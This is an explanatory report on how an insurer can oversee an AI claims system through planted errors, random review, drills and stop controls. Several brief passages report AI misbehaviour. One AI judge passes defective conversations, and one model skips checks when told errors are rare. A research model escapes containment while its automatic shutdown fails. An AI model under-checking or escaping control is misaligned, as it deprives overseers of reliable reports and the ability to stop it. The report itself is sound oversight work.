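Reviewers don't necessarily resent planted errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which baggage screeners said that projected threats made their work more engaging. A reviewer who approves correct recommendations for days on end may be glad to find an error, but is less likely to stay glad if the test scores affect pay.

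### Whether planted errors improve detection

Becker and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments to test whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first, 102 students looked for the letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the students received no feedback on these. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the 250 ordinary ones, each with a T that the computer circled after the student answered. In that condition, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false alarms did not increase.

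Another of the experiments, with 81 students, measured the effect for two kinds of target. The overall catch rate on ordinary displays rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. It rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the target that appeared in 80% of the planted displays. The rise for the other target, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been chance. In a separate experiment, students did not get better at finding a target that the researchers never planted.

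Eye tracking suggests why. Students who often saw a planted T looked first at the shapes that resembled one. They had learned to look for that shape, which doesn't help them find anything that looks different. A claims reviewer who keeps finding planted wrong amounts may likewise check the amount first and get no better at noticing a misread clause.

Planted targets helped even without feedback, so most of the benefit probably came from the students believing that targets were more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback. Without it, the students missed about 30% of the planted targets and couldn't learn from those misses.

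The benefit may be much smaller in an office. In the first experiment, the extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. One planted error per 100 decisions would raise the share of errors in the claims queue from 1% to about 2%. Reaching 25% would take 32 planted errors per reviewer each day, which would increase the workload by almost a third. Evans and colleagues added cancers to radiologists' normal work, raising the share of cancers by a similarly small amount, and the radiologists still missed many of them.

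There is little evidence from real workplaces. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not, but they don't say by how much. The airports that adopted it early may also have improved their training. In the United States, the performance data are classified. Scores rose at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, but every screener there saw projected threats, so without a comparison group the study can't show whether the projected threats caused the rise.

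Planting errors may slightly improve how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that the office plants often, but the main reason to plant them is to measure the catch rate. The office could test for an improvement by planting errors for half its reviewers for six months, then comparing how many errors a second check finds in the claims each half approved.

That comparison should include false alarms. If planted errors raised the catch rate for real errors by 5.7 points, as in the experiment with 81 students, the claims office would stop 114 more errors a year. But it also handles 198,000 correct recommendations a year, so a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.06% would add about as many needless stops. That may be worthwhile if the errors are wrongful denials and the needless stops are short delays, but the office needs to count both to find out.

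## Random review of approved decisions

To find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, an organisation has to recheck some of the decisions its reviewers approved. In a random review, a second person independently decides a random sample of the approved cases.

Other fields already recheck a random sample of the cases their first check cleared. Lawyers who use software to discard irrelevant documents run an "elusion test", which Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier* describes as a manual review of a sample of the discarded documents. In a German study of cervical screening, *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening*, doctors invited a random 5% of the women with two negative tests for a closer examination to learn how much disease both tests had missed.

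### From the draw to the report

The pool should contain every decision approved during the period, including those approved by managers, but no planted test items. Software can draw the day's cases each evening, after reviewers have approved them without knowing which would be picked. The office may then still be able to stop a wrong payment or letter. If the claims office draws 1% of approvals, it will review about ten cases a day, or 2,000 a year, which takes about 133 hours at four minutes each.

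Someone has to review every case the software selects. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, a radiology pilot, doctors completed only 1,705 of 2,241 second reviews, and one doctor completed 26% of their assigned reviews. If busy reviewers skip the longest files, and those files contain the most errors, the estimated error rate will be too low.

The second reviewer should see the claim and its documents, but not the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied the mammograms of 1.12 million women in England, each read by two experts. When the first reader wanted a woman recalled for tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the software hid the first opinion, and 33.0% if it didn't. When the first reader had found nothing, hiding the opinion made practically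 no difference. The screening centres chose whether to hide opinions, so other differences between centres may explain part of the gap.

The first reviewer raised no objection to any of the cases in the claims office's pool, so hiding that decision from the second reviewer may matter less than expected. Hiding the AI's recommendation probably matters more, because false AI findings badly misled the inexperienced readers of brain scans. It also makes the second reviewer reach their own decision, since they can't simply approve the AI's.

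Reviewers could still guess that every case in the pile was an approval. The office can prevent this by mixing in the 2,980 overrides a year that a senior handler rechecks anyway. In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Polish researchers asked experts to re-examine cervical smears that laboratories had apparently misread as normal, and mixed in about twice as many randomly chosen slides so that the experts couldn't tell which were which. The second reviewer also shouldn't work for the first. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* warns of this problem in an American radiology programme that doesn't hide the first report.

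A second reviewer's disagreement doesn't prove that the approved decision was wrong. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that second readings of 99,013 mammograms raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698, but also raised the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, which is more than six extra false alarms for each extra cancer. In the claims office, a third person should therefore settle each disagreement by comparing both decisions without being told who made which. The office should also decide in advance how far two payments can differ before one counts as wrong.

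The office reopens and corrects each claim with a confirmed error. Because it checked only 1% of approvals, each error it finds suggests roughly 100 more among the approvals it didn't check. If the error was a misread flood exclusion, someone should search the other flood denials since the last update. The estimate should exclude errors found in that search, because those denials weren't chosen at random.

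The monthly exception report can give the number of cases drawn, checked and found wrong, with a margin of error. It shouldn't rank reviewers, because a year's checks would find only about one error per reviewer.

### Simple, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every approved decision has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the office divides the decisions into groups and draws a set number from each. In a risk-weighted sample, a decision's chance of selection rises with some measure of its risk.

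Suppose reviewers approve 197,000 recommendations a year and miss 1,000 errors. Of those approvals, 20,000 are for complex claims that reviewers approved very fast, and these contain 400 errors, a rate of 2%. The other 177,000 approvals contain 600 errors, a rate of 0.34%. The office can check 2,000 cases.

| Cases drawn | Errors found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 1,000 missed |
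|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from all approvals | 10 | 310 |
| 400 fast, 1,600 others | 13 | 290 |
| 1,000 fast, 1,000 others | 23 | 340 |
| 2,000 fast, no others | 40 | No estimate possible |

("Typical error" here means one standard deviation.)

Checking only the suspicious cases finds the most errors, but if the office applied the 2% to all its approvals, it would wrongly conclude that reviewers had missed 3,940 errors. It would also have no information about the 177,000 ordinary approvals, where most of the errors are. A new fault that affected only simple claims could go unnoticed for years.

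The two mixed samples avoid this because the office knows each case's chance of selection and can correct for it. If it draws 400 of the 20,000 fast approvals, each error it finds counts as 50. If it draws 1,600 of the 177,000 others, each error counts as about 111. On average, this gives an estimate of 400 errors among the fast approvals and 600 among the others.

The US Internal Revenue Service has long separated audits that estimate unreported tax from audits of suspicious returns. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), it bases the estimate on a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year and leaves out the results of the targeted audits. The researchers used audit data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one sample could serve both purposes. When they picked only the returns with the highest predicted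 yield and modelled the rest, the overall estimate was substantially biased. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. They removed it completely by giving riskier returns a higher but known chance of selection and weighting the results to correct for the difference.

Pinterest uses risk weighting every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. The claims office also needs to give every case some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for cases that could never have been drawn.

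### How many cases to check

With a 50% catch rate, about 0.5% of the claims office's approved decisions are wrong. The chance that a simple random sample of n cases contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 600 cases, or 40 hours of work. A smaller sample with no errors in it proves very little. By the "rule of three", if n cases contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. A clean sample of 100 therefore rules out only rates above 3%, and the AI's recommendations were only 1% wrong before anyone reviewed them.

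Detecting a change takes far more cases. If the catch rate falls from 50% to 10%, the share of approvals that are wrong rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two periods, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases needed in each period is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling an error rate of 0.5% from one of 0.9% takes about 6,800 approved decisions per period. At ten cases a day, the office would need more than three years to collect them for a single period. With planted errors, the office compares catch rates of 50% and 10%, and the same formula gives 17 cases, which the team sees in two days. The number is smaller because every planted error tests whether a reviewer catches errors, while 199 out of 200 approved decisions contain no error.

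The sample size therefore depends on how rare the misses are. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* makes the same point to lawyers about elusion tests. The claims office should use planted errors to detect a sudden decline, and random review to make a yearly estimate and examine the errors themselves.

### If the second reviewer misses errors too

All these figures assume that the second reviewer sees every error. If the reviewer sees only half, the office needs about 1,200 cases instead of 600 for a 95% chance of finding one error, and about 13,700 per period instead of 6,800 to detect the fall in the catch rate.

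How much a second look finds depends on why the first reviewer missed the error. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) found that most misses in laboratory search tasks are chance lapses, which a second look has a fair chance of correcting. But if nobody in the office understands how a flood exclusion works, the second reviewer will make the same mistake and the sample will appear free of errors. An outside specialist should therefore check part of the sample.

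False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. Dobi and colleagues give the relation

share flagged = r × p + f × (1 − p),

where p is the true share of wrong decisions, r is the second reviewer's catch rate and f is their false-alarm rate. With r at 50% and f at 1%, the second reviewer would flag about 25 of the claims office's 2,000 cases. Only five of those would be real errors. Without a third person to settle disagreements, the office would conclude that its reviewers had missed about 2,450 errors instead of 1,000. With one, it would be left with the five real errors and an estimate of about 490.

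If the office knows r, it can also correct for the errors the second reviewer misses by dividing the 490 by 0.5. It can measure r by adding decisions with known errors to the second reviewer's pile.

An AI system would be a much cheaper second reviewer, but it needs the same test. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an AI judge that checked another AI's conversations with people ordering food and drink. In one batch of 100 conversations, the judge passed all 100, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge had often noted such problems in its comments, but the comments did not affect its pass-or-fail decision. When a check like this finds no defects, no formula can correct the result.

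An AI reviewer may also check less when it expects few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told a model how often the drafts it was reviewing contained mistakes, and counted the facts it looked up. In 96% of reviews it made either all nine lookups or none, switching from none to all as the stated error rate rose past a point somewhere between 2% and 5%. If the claims office told such a model that 0.5% of approvals are wrong, it might check none of them. The office could keep the rate out of the instructions, or require every lookup in every case.

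### Finding the AI's real error rate

Recorded overrides alone can't distinguish better recommendations from weaker checking. Random review supplies the missing number:

AI's errors = justified overrides + (approved decisions × share of sampled approvals that are wrong).

Suppose the claims office records 1,000 justified overrides in a year and finds ten errors in 2,000 sampled approvals. That rate of 0.5% implies about 985 missed errors among roughly 197,000 approvals. The AI therefore made about 1,985 errors in 200,000 recommendations, or 1%, and the reviewers caught 50% of those errors.

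These estimates are based on only ten errors, so they are imprecise. The 95% interval for missed errors runs from about 470 to 1,810, which puts the AI's error rate between 0.7% and 1.4% and the catch rate between 36% and 68%.

The catch rate needs to account for the office having rechecked every override but only about 1% of the approvals. Dividing the 1,000 AI errors that reviewers caught by the 1,010 confirmed in total ignores this difference and gives a misleading rate of 99%. Medical researchers have the same problem when they follow up all the patients who test positive but few of those who test negative. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) sets out the standard correction, by the statisticians Begg and Greenes, which scales each group up to its full size, as the formula above does.

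The sample can also help settle a question the office's monthly report left open: whether the AI had improved and reviewers had missed 41 errors, or it hadn't and they had missed 129. A sample of 1,000 of that month's approvals would contain two or three errors on average in the first case and seven or eight in the second. If the office treats five or more errors as a sign of weaker checking, it will be wrong about 10% of the time if the AI has improved and 12% of the time if it hasn't. Reviewing the sample would take about 67 hours, which seems worthwhile.

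### Whether the chance of a check deters careless approval

Reviewers who know that someone may recheck their approvals could take more care over all of them, but theory gives a reason to doubt this when the AI is usually right. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model a worker who dislikes effort and whose pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct. For a simple bonus, they prove that the payment needed to keep the worker checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate bonuses and random spot checks have the same problem, because a worker who approves everything unread will still pass nearly every check.

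In the claims office, a year of random review would find about two errors missed by a reviewer who reads nothing, and about one missed by a reviewer who catches half the errors. If the office planted 200 errors a year, the first reviewer would miss all 200 and the second would miss 100. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend paying a bonus for catching planted errors, because the office decides how many to plant.

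Their model leaves out that real inspectors look at how people worked as well as whether they were right. If the second check includes the approval record, the office can object to a flood denial that a reviewer approved without opening the policy, even if the denial was correct. The second reviewer must also be willing to disagree, because *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026) shows that a reviewer who agrees with everything gives the first person no reason to make an effort.

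The field evidence comes from government spending, pollution control and accounting, not from the approval of AI outputs. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the share of projects due for a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing expenditure by eight percentage points.

In a Brazilian experiment with a smaller increase in audit risk, the government told 120 municipalities that their chance of an audit over the coming year would be about 25%, against roughly 5% elsewhere. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, found that the share of audited purchasing money involved in corruption fell by about ten percentage points, and the share of purchases with signs of corruption by about 15. The quality of health care didn't change. The researchers point out that purchasing officials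 must document every step and can go to prison, while health staff risk at most their jobs and can dispute a patient's claim that the clinic was closed. If this explains the difference, a random check deters carelessness only when records can prove it and it has consequences.

Other results are weaker. Zamboni and Litschig cite a study in Ghana where the threat of an audit had no effect on health workers, and one in India where monitoring nurses' attendance worked at first but had stopped working after 18 months because administrators had undermined it.

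*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, studied pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, whose job, like a claims reviewer's, was to approve or object. Factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a random part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, the rechecks may explain only part of the improvement.

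Research on auditing suggests that passing an inspection may make people less careful. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Aobdia studied the American regulator's inspections of company audits. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), when inspectors found fault with an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year, and its partners spent 20% more. Hours also rose on other audits by the same office or partner. But when an audit passed, as 72% did, its quality fell the next year and the hours spent on it fell the year after that. Claims reviewers would pass about 199 checks in 200, so telling them about each pass could encourage them to relax. The office would do better to report passes as a monthly total.

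When people can predict which work will be checked, they put their effort there. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams at large accounting firms could often predict which audits their own firm would inspect, and concentrated on those. *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* reports that 182 experienced auditors planned more hours for the accounts they expected inspectors to examine, and took the extra hours from other accounts.

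Work that is rarely checked may even get worse. In *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, Bhaskar had 96 people play auditors with one riskier and one safer client. When inspections were aimed almost entirely at the riskier client, effort on that client averaged 3.38 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.54 without inspections. Effort on the safer client hardly differed, but poor decisions about it were twice as common (15.1% with inspections, 7.3% without). This difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.064), though a smaller preliminary experiment found the same pattern. A claims office that rechecked only large or complex claims might therefore get worse decisions on the small ones, which is another reason to give every approval some chance of selection.

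Nobody has established how high that chance needs to be. A 1% rate is lower than Brazil's 25%, but it means each claims reviewer has a decision rechecked about once a day, whereas a Brazilian mayor faced at most one audit a year.

### Proof drills

A second reviewer can recheck a decision only if its record still exists. Laboratories in the Polish smear study refused or failed to supply many of the slides, and the researchers analysed 61% of the suspected misses.

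An organisation can look for such gaps with a proof drill, in which staff must produce the full file on one past case within a fixed time. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* suggests starting with 72 hours. The file should hold much the same details as a good approval record, plus the sources of the main inputs and the name of the person responsible for the review. Someone outside the team should be able to follow it from start to finish.

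Every quarter, the claims office could review one denial approved six months earlier. It should draw the case at random, because a manager who chooses it will probably choose a well-documented one. Staff may find that the system kept the recommendation but not the photograph it was based on, or that nobody recorded which instructions the AI had that week. The Regulatory Review treats such a gap as a weakness to repair and test again, not as proof of wrongdoing.

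The drill tests the records and not the reviewer's attention. A perfect file might show that the reviewer approved a denial after four seconds.

### Comprehension audits

Reviewers can also question approvers to test whether they understood what they approved. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose this for companies where AI systems write most of the code. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice for something like an oral examination. Those people must explain, without an AI system's help, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have filled the gap in their understanding.

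The auditors are supposed to grade what people understood when they accepted the work, not what they learned the night before the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues also rule out disciplinary action, partly because people who don't fear punishment have less reason to cram.

A few audits can reveal a widespread problem. If people would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, by the formula used to calculate the claims office's 600 cases. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried these audits in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature.

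The claims office would need a much shorter version. A reviewer who has approved thousands of claims since March can't be expected to remember any one of them, so the auditor should pick an approval from the same day and spend about ten minutes discussing it. The reviewer could see the documents but not the AI's summary, and explain which clause decided the claim and what evidence would have changed the result. Seventeen of these conversations would take under three hours.

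Some reviewers who approved a claim without reading it will work out an explanation on the spot. The approval record shows whether they opened the policy before approving. A good explanation also doesn't prove that a reviewer would notice a wrong recommendation, which planted errors do test. If reviewers have 20 seconds for each flood claim, most of them will fail, mainly because of their workload.

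## Escalation drills

An escalation drill is a rehearsal in which staff must notice a staged fault, report it and get the system stopped. It is needed because a reviewer can catch a wrong recommendation, and know exactly what is wrong with it, without reporting it. For example, one of ten claims handlers might override a bad flood denial and move on to the next claim. That handler would do well on a planted-error test, but if the AI has started to misread every flood policy, the other nine are getting the same bad denials and will approve some of them.

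A drill mostly tests what happens after a reviewer notices a problem. The reviewer has to suspect the system, not just the one case, and report it to someone with the authority to stop the AI. That person has to decide whether to stop it, the stop has to work, and the office has to keep settling claims without the AI. Gaube and colleagues point out that people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to take it. Planted errors test only part of that understanding and don't test control. Routine escalation reports don't fill the gap, because they count only what staff chose to report. Physicians, for example, have failed to report that an AI had worsened.

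Planted errors can make escalation less likely. At one planted error per 100 decisions, about half the wrong recommendations that a claims reviewer sees are tests. A reviewer who finds three errors in a morning may assume that the office is testing more than usual and not report them. The office should ask reviewers to report any cluster of errors, even if they think it is a test.

### What a delay costs

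The claims office makes 125 decisions an hour. The number of wrong recommendations that reach its reviewers before someone stops a fault is

errors exposed = decisions per hour × hours until the stop × share wrong.

If a fault makes one recommendation in five wrong, a three-hour delay exposes 375 decisions and 75 errors. A 24-minute delay exposes 50 decisions and 10 errors. Timing each stage shows where the delay arises. The office's first drill and a later repeat might go like this:

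| Stage | First drill | Errors exposed in first drill | Repeat drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer suspects the system | 24 minutes | 10 | 12 minutes |
| The reviewer reports it | 48 minutes | 20 | 3 minutes |
| The report reaches someone with authority | 72 minutes | 30 | 4 minutes |
| That person orders a stop | 24 minutes | 10 | 3 minutes |
| The recommendations stop | 12 minutes | 5 | 2 minutes |
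| Total | 180 minutes | 75 | 24 minutes |

If reviewers had noticed the fault at once, they would have prevented only 10 of the 75 errors in the first drill. The other 65 arose during delays in escalating it, such as when a reviewer wondered whether to mention it or a message sat in the inbox of a team leader who was out.

Stopping the AI doesn't correct the decisions that reviewers have already approved. If reviewers catch 50% of errors, they would have approved 37 or 38 of the 75 errors, along with about 300 correct recommendations. Rechecking them at four minutes each would take about 22 hours, compared with about three hours after a 24-minute delay.

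Reviewers can suspect a problem with the system sooner if they share what they find. At a 50% catch rate, one reviewer would override a little more than one of these errors an hour and might take each for an ordinary slip. The whole team would override 12 or 13 an hour, compared with fewer than one in a normal hour. If everyone posts their overrides in a shared channel, the third appears after about 14 minutes on average, while a reviewer working alone would need almost two and a half hours to find three.

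Review fatigue also slows escalation. If reviewers caught only 10% of errors, the team would take 72 minutes to reach its third override. An automatic alert that counts overrides has the same weakness. An alert set at eight overrides in an hour would go off by chance about once a year. During the fault, it would go off in about 96% of hours if reviewers caught half the errors, but in fewer than 3% if fatigue cut their catch rate to 10%.

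In a real incident at OpenAI, nearly nine-tenths of the delay in stopping a model came after a person knew about the alert. On 20 September 2026, a research model reached outside its restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. The reported times don't show how much of that period people spent deciding and how much they spent getting the job to stop. A drill should record the two separately.

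### Discussion exercises and live drills

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imagined fault. It is cheap, can't harm a claimant, and is good at exposing gaps in a plan, such as two managers who each believe the other has the authority to stop the system. But people tend to say they would phone the team leader at once, and the exercise can't show whether they would, or whether the team leader would answer.

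CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two tabletop exercises run by the US government's cyber-defence agency. Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024) reports that the first took place on 13 June 2024 with more than 50 AI experts. They spent four hours on a simulated security incident in an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information between organisations. The second exercise tested a draft playbook for such incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA says that the exercises helped refine the playbook, as discussion exercises should, but it gives no measurements of whether anyone responded faster or better afterwards.

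In a live drill, staff work through a staged fault with their real equipment. If the organisation announces the date, people can practise without much stress and managers can arrange cover. An announced drill also shows whether the stop button and the backup procedure work. Only an unannounced drill shows whether busy people notice a fault they aren't expecting, and whether they can reach someone on an ordinary working day.

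Hospitals have the best measurements of live drills. Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, compared 13 announced and five unannounced drills in the emergency department of a hospital in Quebec. Each lasted about half an hour, used a manikin as the patient and ended with a debriefing. One researcher watched only for latent safety threats, which are hidden hazards, such as missing equipment, that could harm a real patient. The announced drills exposed 14 threats and the unannounced ones five, about one per drill in both groups.

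The unannounced drills were harder to run. The hospital cancelled four of the nine it had planned because nurses were too few or too exhausted. It also cancelled four of 17 announced drills, because of pandemic restrictions. An average of 8.4 patients left without seeing a doctor in the six hours after an unannounced drill, compared with 4.3 after an announced one. With only five unannounced drills, other differences between those days could explain the gap. Truchot and colleagues conclude that both kinds are safe, which seems slightly too strong given that result. In 13 interviews, staff preferred announced drills and described stress, including fear of their colleagues' judgement.

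Announced drills look like the better choice on these numbers, but their participants were volunteers who came in before their shifts, so the drills couldn't show whether staff on duty would have been free to respond. An organisation that wants to know this has to accept some disruption.

Larger programmes of unannounced drills also find many hazards. In *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation*, 74 drills across one hospital exposed 106 distinct threats. Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, in *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, found almost one system error per drill and judged that most would have made treatment worse, for instance by delaying it. They weren't specifically looking for such errors, so a drill built around a suspected weakness might find more.

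There is less evidence that drills change what people do. *In-situ Interprofessional Perinatal Drills* reports that teams caring for mothers and newborns found 34 hidden threats in structured debriefings and followed their emergency checklist more closely as training continued. This is encouraging, but following a checklist in a drill doesn't show that teams would do better in a real emergency.

Nobody has yet shown that escalation drills make people better at overseeing AI. The hospital results may not carry over well, because everyone present at a cardiac arrest knows that somebody must act, while a fault in a claims system looks like a series of ordinary mistakes spread across ten screens. The hospital drills are therefore better evidence about finding the right equipment or person than about noticing that something is wrong.

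An insurer with 20 offices could test fairly cheaply whether drills lead staff to call a stop sooner. It could run quarterly drills for a year in ten offices chosen at random, then stage the same unannounced fault in all 20 and compare how long the two groups take. Ideally, the fault would be one that no office had practised.

### Running a drill in the claims office

The office might begin with a one-hour discussion, hold an announced drill a month later, and then run an unannounced one every six months. Each live drill needs a fault, and three are worth staging early on:

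- **A sudden rise in wrong recommendations.** The AI stops subtracting the excess, which is the part of a loss that the claimant pays, and one recommendation in five is now wrong.
- **A missing data feed.** Photographs stop arriving, but the AI carries on making recommendations without them. Nothing on the screen is false, so reviewers have to notice an absence.
- **An absent supervisor.** The team leader is unreachable for the afternoon. This works best in combination with another fault, because it shows whether anyone knows who the deputy is.

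For the first of these, the office can use prepared claims like its planted errors, with the same safeguards against triggering real payments and letters. It would add about 25 an hour to the queue, among 100 real claims. The faults should share a cause, because 25 unrelated mistakes would give reviewers no pattern to find. The office must also switch off the message that normally tells reviewers they have found a test item, or the first catch will end the drill.

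A three-hour drill would postpone 75 real claims, so the office should set a maximum length, keep urgent claims out of the affected queue, and name an observer who can end the drill at any time. It should also list in advance what would cancel the drill, such as a storm that week or two reviewers off sick. The Quebec hospital used such a list. Staff also need a phrase that means "this part is real", in case a genuine fault occurs during the drill.

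As with planted errors, reviewers should know that unannounced drills happen, but not when. The AI supplier and anyone else outside the office who might get an alarming phone call should know the date. The observer notes when each stage ends and doesn't help anyone. If no one has reported the fault when the time runs out, the observer ends the drill and records the failure to report as the result.

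After staff stop the AI, the drill should continue until they have settled a few claims without it and listed the decisions approved since the fault began. The second task depends on good approval records, and an office may well find that it can't produce the list.

The debriefing should take place the same day. It helps to ask each person when they first thought something was odd and what they did next, because people often notice something long before anyone reports it. In the programme of 74 cardiac arrest drills, the hospital ranked each hazard it found by multiplying its likely frequency by its severity. The claims office can rank its own hazards the same way, give each repair an owner and a date, and then stage a similar fault to see whether the repair worked.

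Each drill gives only one time per stage, and that time may depend on chance, such as whether the team leader was at lunch. An improvement from 180 minutes to 24 is probably real, but one from 40 to 30 could easily be luck. With two or three drills a year, the office will learn more from the hazards it finds than from the trend in its times.

### Who can stop the system, and how fast

Financial trading has firmer rules on this than most fields. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that they can stop one without stopping everything.

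Under the regulation, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a separate risk-control function that doesn't report to the trader and can challenge them. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Firms must periodically test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, to make sure that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. The claims office could copy this test with a few phone calls.

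Each firm must assess its systems, controls and continuity plans once a year and correct any deficiencies it finds. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the resulting report, and senior management approves it. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, lists the kill function and the continuity arrangements as separate items in its template for the assessment. Firms must also test their continuity arrangements every year. Their plans must cover the loss of staff, suppliers and data, and provide another way to manage open orders and positions after a shutdown. Firms also run a separate stress test, which must not affect the live system, at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

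The regulation imposes these duties but provides no evidence of how quickly firms stop a faulty algorithm in practice. The kill function also can't reverse a completed trade, just as the claims office can't recall a letter that has gone out.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out how the company contains and monitors its most capable models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if that system fails.

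According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's stop acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. It can take up to 35 seconds because a stored permission has to expire first, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The company also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or break through the barriers around them.

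Those attempts test whether the containment holds, not whether a person will answer an alert at three in the morning and feel entitled to halt an expensive training run. The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop, so in the September incident a stop that fast would have removed most of the delay only if the decision had come promptly.

In the claims office, 35 seconds covers about one decision, so a faster switch would hardly matter. The office would gain far more by letting any reviewer pause the AI's recommendations for one type of claim for 30 minutes without asking anyone. The team leader could extend the pause, and the head of claims could stop the whole system.

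Restarting should be harder than stopping. Under the trading rules, a system that has repeated a strategy a set number of times shuts itself off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Before a restart, the claims office could require someone to check 21 new recommendations chosen at random, and then the head of claims to approve it. If one in five recommendations were still wrong, the check would find no errors less than 1% of the time. It takes under an hour and a half, but if 5% were still wrong, it would find no errors about a third of the time.

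### How drills go wrong

Some drills are so predictable that everyone passes. If the office stages the same fault on the first Monday of every quarter, the drill will soon test only whether people remember the script. The hour, the type of claim and the person who is absent should change from one drill to the next, and someone besides the manager who wrote the procedure should help choose the fault. After two or three easy successes, the office should make the drill harder, perhaps by running it on a day with twice the usual number of claims.

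Other organisations punish people who raise a false alarm, often without meaning to. A reviewer who halts the queue for nothing and is criticised for it at the next appraisal won't do it again, and neither will anyone who saw it happen. Yet false alarms can do little harm. Suppose each alarm pauses the AI for half an hour, delaying about 63 claims, and only one alarm in ten is real. Ten alarms then briefly delay about 625 claims. If the real one stops the AI after 24 minutes instead of three hours, it prevents 65 wrong recommendations. That is nearly ten short delays for each wrong recommendation avoided, which is worthwhile if many of the errors are wrongful denials.

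The office should therefore keep reasonable false alarms out of appraisals, just as it keeps out near-miss reports. If most of these false alarms come from the same harmless oddity in the system, the office should fix it.

The hardest problem is that stopping the AI can create more work than the team can handle. Suppose 125 claims arrive each hour, and each of ten handlers needs 12 minutes to decide a claim without the AI. Together they can decide 50 claims an hour, so a four-hour stop leaves a backlog of 300. If a careful check of a recommendation takes four minutes, the team can handle 150 claims an hour once the AI is back. That is only 25 more than arrive, so the backlog takes another 12 working hours to clear. A team leader who expects to be held responsible for the backlog will wait for more evidence while the errors continue. Reviewers under pressure to clear it may also check less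 carefully just after the system has failed.

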